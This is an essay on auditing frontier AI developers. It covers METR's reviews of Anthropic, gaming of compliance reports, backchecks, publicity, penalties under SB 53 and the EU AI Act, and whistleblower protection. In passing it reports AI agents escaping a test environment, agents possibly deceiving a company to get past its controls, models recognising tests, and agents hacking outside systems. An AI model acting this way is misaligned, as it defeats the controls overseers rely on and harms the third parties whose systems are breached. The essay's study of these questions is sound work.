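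Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

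The two conclusions agree on "low" but rest on different reasons, which an official who read only the conclusions would have missed. The difference matters for later models. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a more capable successor may be safe too, but if it is safe because it could not do much harm, that reason weakens with every release.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, without altering any conclusions. Even if a company never publicly uses its veto, readers can be misled because they cannot know whether other reviews went unpublished. New York employers who paid for bias audits and then did not post them created the same uncertainty. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's later work in the agreement it announced five days before this review came out.

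The second row in the table shows what more access can add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is meant to trigger preparation before the danger arrives, so a dispute about whether a model has crossed it can matter even when both sides think the present risk is low.

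METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing a whole company can reveal dangers from unreleased models that a review of one public model would miss. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the pilot cannot show how an auditor would fare with a developer that refused.

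### Checking the procedure or the product

A procedural audit checks whether a firm followed the required steps, while a substantive audit checks whether the product or practice is as safe as claimed. METR's reviews are substantive. A procedural auditor could have given Anthropic's risk report full marks for having a section on each required topic.

Procedural audits are cheaper, need less access, and are more likely to lead two competent auditors to the same conclusion. They also suit a field without settled safety tests, because an auditor who declares a model safe on poor evidence may do more harm than one who confirms only that the company ran its tests. Their weakness, as Michael Power described, is that an organisation can perfect its records without changing its work.

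A procedural audit achieves more when the developer's promises are precise. An auditor checking xAI's limit on dishonesty would need only the test result, and would have caught the release that exceeded the limit. If a developer promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate", an auditor could find that it consulted nobody and still record compliance.

An auditor can also repeat part of the developer's work. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests. The auditor reruns a random 200 of them and counts 180 refusals, or 90%. If the true rate were 98%, chance would typically move the result by about one percentage point, so an eight-point gap needs another explanation. The auditor would need the same version of the model, the same settings and the original requests. Repeating tests takes far less work than designing new ones, but it cannot show whether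 the developer chose good tests.

### Known dates and thin evidence

Plants in both halves of the Gujarat experiment knew when the auditor would come, so they could run their filters that day. An AI company might likewise assign its best staff to monitoring during an audit week. But announcing a visit lets the company make the right engineers available and set up a secure environment, and it keeps staff from mistaking the auditor's simulated attack for a real one. Some tests don't need this preparation and can be unannounced. For example, an auditor can buy access to a model as an ordinary customer, or choose at the last moment which month's monitoring records to examine.

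Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate what happens when a company reports a figure in 12 successive rounds and an auditor examines some of them. They test five ways of gaming the reports:

- reporting the figure from two rounds earlier
- adding five percentage points to the truth
- making five estimates and reporting the best
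- using less evidence, and exaggerating, when the true figure is poor
- reporting honestly in rounds that the auditor will examine and exaggerating in the rest

They pair these with five audit policies. The auditor may check once, check every third round, check four random rounds, require a minimum amount of evidence, or start with two audits and then check every later round if either reveals a gap.

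The simulation separates two ways to escape detection. A company can exaggerate when nobody is looking, or it can supply so little evidence that the exaggeration could be chance. The auditor flags a report p, based on n cases, if it differs from the true value by more than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

plus any tolerance the regulator allows. Suppose a company's safeguards block 35% of a certain kind of attack and it reports 40%. With 1,000 tests, the allowance for chance is 3.0 percentage points, so the auditor flags the five-point gap. With 100 tests it is 9.6 points, and the same exaggeration passes. Requiring at least 500 tests would reduce it to 4.3 points and close this escape route.

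Evidence requirements do not help with the other route, in which a company exaggerates only in rounds it knows will not be audited. If it knows which four of the 12 rounds the auditor will examine, it can exaggerate in the other eight and never be caught. Looking harder after a suspicious result also fails, because the company behaves perfectly in the first two audits and so never arouses suspicion. If the auditor draws the four rounds by lot and keeps them secret, a company that exaggerates in eight rounds has only a one in 495 chance that all four audits fall on its honest ones. The secrecy is necessary because a company can exploit a random schedule published in advance as easily as a regular one.

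Strict monitoring can also wrongly flag honest companies. Each audit in this design has about a 5% chance of flagging an accurate report, so an honest company has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over four audits. Burnat and Davidson also test a stricter threshold that corrects for this, but it detects some exaggerations later.

The benchmark is a stress test with invented companies, and nobody has calibrated it against the behaviour of real ones. Its companies have no profits or penalties to weigh, and its auditor always learns the true figure in a round it examines. Auditors of real AI models often cannot learn the true figure, because no one knows how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. A model that recognises tests is a further problem, because it can still recognise them when the audit date is hidden from the company.

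### How many reports to recheck

Who audits the auditor is partly a question of arithmetic. If an auditor falsifies a share q of its reports and someone rechecks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false report is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an auditor falsifies 20% of reports, rechecking one report has a 20% chance of finding a falsified one, and rechecking ten raises the chance of finding at least one to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If an auditor falsifies only 5%, ten rechecks have a 40% chance, and it would take 45 to reach 90%.

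This assumes that a recheck always exposes a false report. If it does so 80% of the time, the figure of 89% falls to about 83%. Suppose also that 5% of an honest auditor's readings disagree with the recheck because of measurement error. A regulator who rechecked ten readings per auditor and punished any disagreement would then punish 40% of honest auditors. If the regulator acted only on two or more disagreements, it would wrongly accuse about 9% of honest auditors and catch about 73% of those who falsify a fifth of their reports. The Gujarat scheme avoided much of this problem by adjusting auditors' pay according to their average accuracy instead of accusing anyone over a single reading.

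Frontier AI has too few developers for a regulator to recheck ten whole audits a year, but the regulator could recheck individual findings. If ten of an audit report's 50 findings are false, a random sample of ten different findings has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the false ones. The team that does the rechecking should not compete with the auditor for the developer's business. Gujarat used engineering colleges that could never audit the industrial plants themselves, and universities or a government institute might fill that role for AI.

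### What to publish

Publishing a full audit report lets outsiders judge the auditor as well as the company. It may also give attackers a list of weak points and give rivals useful research. The usual compromise is to publish a redacted version, which leaves readers unsure whether the missing parts mattered.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusually open about what it leaves out. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was free to say so and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its rivals move faster, which is a plausible concern in a study of how fast AI is speeding up AI research. The removals still mean that readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, and METR adds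 that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

An official should also check what can be redacted by reading the clause that governs the particular audit, rather than relying on a general announcement. According to Сизов, when Anthropic announced the new access, it said that it could require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. Both of METR's November publications describe a right to redact any non-public information, though separate terms may have applied to that work.

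A regulator can reduce the problem by receiving the full report while the public gets the redacted one. But secrets could then also leak from the regulator's office, which needs staff who can understand the full report. Either way, the auditor should state whether each conclusion depends on something the public cannot see.

### The Illinois audit, point by point

The table compares the audits that SB 315 will require from 2028 with the options above.

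| Choice | What SB 315 requires | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer hires the auditor | The same as in Gujarat before the reform |
| Payment | The fee cannot depend on the findings, and the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer | Prevents payment for a result, but not the hope of repeat business |
| Competence | Expertise in frontier model safety and generally accepted auditing standards | Useful, but such standards grew up around company accounts and do not explain how to test a model |
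| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, with security measures such as on-site review and limits on copying | Potentially strong, depending on who decides what is necessary |
| Scope | Whether the developer substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency reports, and how good its internal controls are | Procedural |
| Timing | Every year | Predictable |
| Backchecks | No routine second measurement | Weaker than the Gujarat reform |
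| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days; the developer keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards | Stronger than a confidential filing; officials can request access |

Requiring that an auditor's fee not depend on its findings addresses only part of the conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh first report that loses the client would cost the auditor $8 million in later fees. Gujarat's audits were unreliable even though it had certified auditors and penalties for false reports.

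Illinois has some advantages that Gujarat lacked. The lead auditor has to sign the report, and journalists, rival companies and safety researchers will read it closely. An auditor with a handful of famous clients has more to lose from a public mistake than one that audits dozens of textile mills. In Europe, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, who have still given many negative opinions.

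The audit's limited scope is a more serious weakness, because the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks. An auditor who finds a material deviation must describe it, include the developer's reasons and make a recommendation. This could be valuable if the framework contains firm limits. If it does not, there is little to deviate from, so the audit gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague. The auditor's duty to assess internal controls is a partial remedy, because it gives a conscientious auditor grounds to report that nobody could tell whether the company had followed a particular promise.

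Illinois could improve the audits before 2028 without requiring anyone to judge whether each model is safe. The best-supported change would be to adopt the Gujarat package as a whole, with the state assigning auditors and paying them from a levy. Developers will already pay the state fees for administering the law, so the state has a way to collect the money, though using it to pay auditors would probably require new legislation. A smaller step would be for the state to hire a second team to recheck ten findings at one developer each year, chosen at random after the auditor has signed. The developer would have to give that team access, and it is unclear whether the state could require this.

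## Making audit findings public and costly

An accurate audit changes little if the regulator can easily ignore it. Gujarat's Pollution Control Board barely read the audits it received, and New York City's DCWP declined to fully investigate violations that a state auditor had listed. A finding has more effect when enough people know the regulator has it that ignoring it would cause the regulator more trouble than acting on it.

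### Why a known gap can last for years

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) studies coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others do too. Telling everyone a fact doesn't solve such a problem unless the fact becomes common knowledge. In one example, President Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977, and major riots followed. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller and replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had changed, but not how many others had noticed.

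An official, a large customer and an employee may each have noticed that a powerful company's safety report says little, but whoever complains alone risks a quarrel with the company. Complaining together would be safer, but none of them knows whether the others would join in.

The economist Timur Kuran explains why people in this position may even praise what they privately doubt. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) calls this preference falsification and models it as a choice between facing disapproval for speaking honestly and losing some integrity by speaking dishonestly. The disapproval shrinks as more people take the same side, and the loss of integrity hurts most for those who disagree most strongly. Kuran's 1995 book applies the idea to communism, among other cases. Cass Sunstein's review of the book in The New Republic, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, recounts how the Soviet Writers'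 Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak, whom its members widely admired.

Suppose ten people know that a developer's filings are hollow. The first will say so once one other person has, the second once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs ten. Nobody speaks, because nobody will go first. If an auditor then publishes a finding, the first person speaks too, which is enough to prompt the second, and so on until all ten have spoken. But if the third person needs four others to have spoken instead of three, the process stops after two people. No outsider could have seen this small difference in caution beforehand, so it is hard to predict when the pretense will collapse.

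Collapses of a shared pretence look inevitable afterwards, as Kuran points out, because people who had kept quiet now reveal what they thought. An investigator should therefore be wary of officials who say after a scandal that everyone knew, and give more weight to what they wrote before it.

Kuran also thinks that people's private beliefs can shift towards the ones they state publicly. An official who joins an agency after years of hollow filings may sincerely believe that the filings are real safety evidence. The pretence then ends without anyone exposing it, because fewer people know that the filings are hollow. Sunstein cautions that Kuran has identified one factor in social change, not a general law. The theory also deals with whole societies, whereas an AI regime may depend on a few dozen people who can talk to one another directly.

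### What changes when a finding is public

In the inspection game, a regulator that lost more by acting on a violation than it gained had no reason to look for one. A published audit finding changes this, even if the fine and the law stay the same. The auditor has already done the inspection, so the regulator saves the cost of doing it. The finding also raises awkward questions about reports the regulator accepted in earlier years, whether or not it acts, so those questions are no longer a reason to hold back. Doing nothing now hurts the regulator too, because legislators and journalists can ask why it didn't act.

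In the earlier example of complete pretence, the regulator gained 5 from a finding, lost 4.5 by acting on it and paid 1 to inspect. If someone else pays for the inspection, the regulator gains 0.5 by acting. If it lost 7 by acting instead of 4.5, it would be 2 worse off overall, and would act only if ignoring the finding left it more than 2 worse off. As before, the developer does the work once it thinks the chance of being caught and punished is above 40%.

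Publishing a finding may not be enough to create consequences for ignoring it. European scientists had publicly reported the gap between laboratory and road emissions for years, but the responsible committee did not agree on binding limits for a road test until the month after the American notice to Volkswagen. Unlike the reports, which described a general problem that nobody in particular had to answer for, the notice named a company and a law it had broken.

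An audit finding should name the developer, quote the promise and state what the developer did instead. Pinker, in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), argues that blunt statements create common knowledge and euphemisms do not. Someone who reads "The company released the model without the test it had promised" knows that other readers understood it too, whereas "Opportunities exist to strengthen pre-release documentation" lets each reader pretend to have missed the point.

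An auditor who sends a report to the attorney general, the legislature and the developer's largest customers should also list them all on the first page, so that each knows who else has it. Chwe compares this kind of openness to copying people openly on an email rather than blind. Both deliver the same message, but only open copying shows each recipient who else received it. *When do institutions suddenly collapse*, which simulates Kuran's theory, gives some support to listing the recipients. In the simulation, how much people knew about others' behaviour was crucial to whether a cascade started, and the knowledge of early followers mattered considerably more than the influence of the first movers.

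A legislature could also require the regulator to respond publicly to each adverse finding by a set date, either by acting or by explaining why not. Under the Illinois audit law, the Attorney General will receive redacted reports, but the law does not appear to require a reply.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that publicity changes the behaviour of regulated firms comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the workplaces they regulate. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied what happened after OSHA began in 2009 to issue press releases about serious violators.

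Studying this is difficult because firms with press releases are worse than firms without them, and their neighbours may be worse too. Johnson got around this by using an internal OSHA rule. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told seven of its ten regional offices to issue a release when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, and set the cutoff at $45,000 for the other three. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but it was far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. OSHA did not announce the cutoff publicly, so employers had no obvious way to aim for a penalty just under it.

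After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports smaller improvements up to 50 kilometres away. OSHA sees violations only where it inspects, and a press release might affect which workplaces it inspects. But Johnson also found fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents, and OSHA does not choose those inspections in the same way.

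Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the method. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA made about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations were about 30% lower. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. The ratio gives

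311 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 194

which is close to 210, and rounding probably explains the difference. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier version of the study, Johnson (2017) gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. The calculation also leaves out any effect that an inspection has on neighbouring firms. And a release needs an inspection to report, so publicity makes inspections more effective but cannot replace them.

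Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy, told Safety+Health that too many other things affect safety to credit a press release with improving it, and doubted that the effect would last. Comparing workplaces on either side of the cutoff answers much of the first objection, but the second is harder to dismiss. Foulke also noted that an employer with a hundred smaller violations would get no press release, so the policy missed some firms with widespread problems. A reader of the magazine objected that OSHA publicised penalties before employers had time to contest them. An AI auditor could address that objection by publishing the developer's reply alongside the finding.

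Publicity led workplaces to improve in areas with strong unions, whether or not they had a union themselves, but not where unions were weak, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). This is probably because workers with bargaining power could use news stories to demand changes. Customers sometimes reacted too. For example, Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after a press release about it.

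Frontier AI differs too much from a poultry plant for the size of these effects to be a good guide. The industry has only a handful of developers, and they already follow each other's news closely. AI researchers are scarce and can change employers easily, which may give them some of the leverage that unions gave factory workers. Business customers also have leverage if they can easily switch to another model. If neither group cares about a finding, publishing it may achieve as little as a press release in an area without strong unions.

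### How much a violation can cost

Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. The same could be true of the largest AI developers, because the maximum fines in state law are small for them.

| | Revenue of 500 million | Revenue of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one violation of SB 53 | 1 million (0.2%) | 1 million (0.005%) |
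| Maximum under the EU AI Act | 15 million (3%) | 600 million (3%) |
| SB 53 violations needed to match the EU maximum | 15 | 600 |
| New York violations needed to match it | 6 | 201 |

The EU's two limits, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, only the EU's maximum fine grows with the company. California's actual fines may be below its maximum, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

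Penalties for repeated violations would reach a significant share of revenue much sooner for the smaller company than for the larger one. If a court treated twelve missing risk ratings as twelve violations, the maximum penalty would be $12 million. That is 2.4% of the smaller company's revenue, which is close to the European limit, but 0.06% of the larger company's.

For the larger company, the result depends on whether each day of a violation counts separately. Under California's law on labelling AI-generated content, each day is a new violation with a fine of $5,000, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. A company that broke that law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, more than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. SB 53's penalty section has no such rule. If a court counted days anyway, a developer that ignored its own framework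 for 90 days could owe $90 million, and the larger company would reach the European maximum after 600 days.

In the earlier hypothetical case, an early release was worth $20 million. California's Attorney General would have to prove at least 20 violations to cancel out that gain. In Europe, a greater than 3.3% chance of the maximum fine would deter a company with a turnover of 20 billion. But the European Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so the real chance is unknown.

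Lost business may matter more than either. If a public finding cost the larger company 0.1% of its sales, the loss would be $20 million, or 20 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

### Enforcers and courts outside the arrangement

An enforcer that has never dealt with a developer has no record of accepted reports to defend and does not depend on the developer's help. New York's Comptroller could criticise DCWP's work because it had not done that work itself. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on general laws that predate the AI rules. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

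SB 53 narrows this route by allowing only the Attorney General to sue for its penalties. If that office doesn't sue, no city, customer or advocacy group can do so instead. A legislature worried about shared pretence could let a second official sue, though this would risk duplicate or politically motivated cases.

Liability for harm bypasses the regulator. In the model of vendors who stop at the visible minimum, Burnat and Davidson show that penalties tied to harm make a vendor more careful even when its efforts are hard to verify. In their worked example, liability of about 0.42 eliminates the harm, as does an independent audit of the same size. If the regulator acts on only one case in ten, the liability needed rises to only about 0.58, while the audit needed rises to 5.8.

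A lawsuit can also make internal documents public, which helps end a pretence of compliance. But people don't sue over near misses, and when harm does occur, the injured person has to show that the model caused it, which is difficult if an attacker also used other tools. A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability deters too little when the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets.

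### How far whistleblower protection reaches

An employee can expose a pretence before anyone is hurt. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* adds that companies must offer an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, and that in a retaliation case the court can make the employer prove its innocence and pay the employee's legal fees.

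Critics and defenders of SB 53 disagree over which employees should qualify for its whistleblower protection. The act's special protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the relevant risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Defenders can answer that California's general employment law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. That law would probably protect an engineer outside the safety team who reported that the company had skipped a test promised in its framework, because violating the framework violates SB 53.

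Both sides are partly right, and they differ over conduct that is dangerous but possibly legal. Suppose an engineer who maintains servers had noticed AI agents escaping from a test environment in the spring of 2026. The special protection would not apply, because the engineer had no responsibility for risk. If nobody was hurt and the agents had not deceived the company to get past its controls, the company may not have had to report the escape, so the engineer might have had no breach of the law to report. General law might still protect the engineer if the agents had broken into someone else's system, but few people would risk their career on that argument.

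Another limitation is that every recipient on SB 53's list is an official or works for the company. If the official who receives a report would rather not act, its contents stay private. Illinois has also amended its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports of breaches of its AI act. The amendment does not specify who must receive the report, so it may cover an employee who goes to the press.

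### When honest statements become liabilities

The main objection to these measures is that companies will say less. Lawyers will advise developers to promise little if broken promises bring penalties, and to admit little if prosecutors quote their admissions. Regulators would then get cleaner documents with less information, which is the problem they started with.

Recent AI frameworks support part of this objection. Anthropic's legal document contains less than its voluntary policy, and OpenAI's is full of qualifications. But Google and xAI had already weakened promises in their voluntary frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so legal risk cannot explain the whole trend. Competition is at least as plausible a cause.

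Companies have been slower to stop publishing unfavourable results. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, during a state investigation, OpenAI still reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This difference fits SB 53, under which a developer can be fined for breaking an accurate and specific promise, but not for a false statement about risk that was reasonable and made in good faith. Honest test results therefore carry less risk under the act than firm commitments do, though they carry more risk in other lawsuits. California's complaint, which quotes one of OpenAI's admissions, is only three weeks old, so the system cards of 2027 will better show whether companies keep publishing such results.

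In 1995 Congress changed American securities law to give companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, as long as they labelled them as forecasts and added meaningful warnings. The accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology companies then issued more forecasts, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had kept some quiet. But another accounting researcher, Douglas Skinner, had found in 1994 that companies were especially likely to announce large earnings disappointments early. A plausible reason is that shareholders sue companies that seem to have hidden bad news. AI laws could therefore encourage candour by reducing liability for speaking and increasing liability for staying silent.

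Under a protected incident reporting scheme, American pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected. The scheme collects reports of near misses, which no one outside the cockpit might otherwise learn about.

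California's AI law, SB 53, does little to collect reports of near misses. Amendments limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. With a protected reporting channel, officials might have learned earlier about the dozens of loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI reportedly had not made public.

The difficult choice is how much to protect companies from penalties when they report incidents. Burnat and Davidson measure the pressure from incident reports as the share of incidents that officials hear about multiplied by the size of the penalty that follows. They treat the two as separate, but a heavy penalty may discourage reporting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies report 10% of incidents when they face the full penalty and 60% when they face half of it. Counting the full penalty as 1, the pressure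 is 0.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. With complete immunity they might report 90%, but the pressure would be zero because no penalty would follow. This example suggests reducing penalties for companies that report promptly, instead of abolishing them.

Aviation's method would need changes for AI. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident would often identify the company. A developer might also report a deliberate violation just before someone else exposed it. The protection should therefore cover only the report itself, so that prosecutors could still prove the same facts with evidence found elsewhere. It should not cover deliberate violations or actual harm.

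Confidential reporting can also create a new shared pretence, because the regulator and the company would know about failures that the public does not. To prevent this, the office that receives the reports should regularly publish the number and types of incidents and what developers changed as a result.

### How a reform becomes a ritual again

OSHA's policy shows how easily a successful reform can lapse. The first Trump administration discontinued the policy, according to Safety+Health. ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* reports that the agency issued no press releases for five weeks after 19 January 2017, and that the next one celebrated a partnership with a construction trade group. The releases later resumed, then stopped again in January 2025, according to Humber's *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (2025). Six senators reported that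 OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections in 2025 and issued 42% fewer fines for severe violations, according to Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026). By the summer of 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* again included employers facing large fines, such as more than $700,000 for a pulp mill in Maine.

No law required the press releases, so each administration could decide whether to issue them. Keeping the cutoff secret made Johnson's study possible, but it also made the policy easier to abandon. If OSHA had announced that it would issue a release within a week of every penalty above $40,000, anyone could have counted the penalties that had no release.

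A regime can also keep all its procedures while they lose their effect. Developers learn what auditors look for, auditors come to depend on their clients, and journalists lose interest in repeated adverse findings. Because the decline is gradual, many people may notice a little of it, but none can say when it happened. Regular public measurements can give them a specific event to point to.

The most useful measurement compares auditors' results with backchecks. In this invented example, judging by the auditors' figures alone, developers would seem to have become much safer.

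| Share of checked claims that proved false | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| According to backchecks | 20% | 21% | 20% |

The backchecks show that the developers have not changed and the auditors have become more lenient. With 100 claims in each sample, the difference in the second year could be due to chance, but the difference in the third year probably could not. A regulator could detect the decline earlier by checking more claims each year.

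Other signs may appear before the results change. The regulator may take longer to answer findings, or auditors may decline to give an opinion more often. Developers may copy more of their reports from the previous year's and make fewer promises that include a number or a date. Each of these has innocent explanations, so a change in several at once is more worrying than a change in one. The number of audits is a poor guide, because there can be just as many when they are done only for show.

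An anonymous survey could measure the pretence. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did. A legislature's auditor could ask an agency's staff whether they think developers' filings reflect what the developers do, and how they think their colleagues would answer. If 80% privately doubted the filings but believed that most of their colleagues trusted the filings, the agency would be close to a shared pretence. Publishing the result would show the staff that most of their colleagues had the same doubts.
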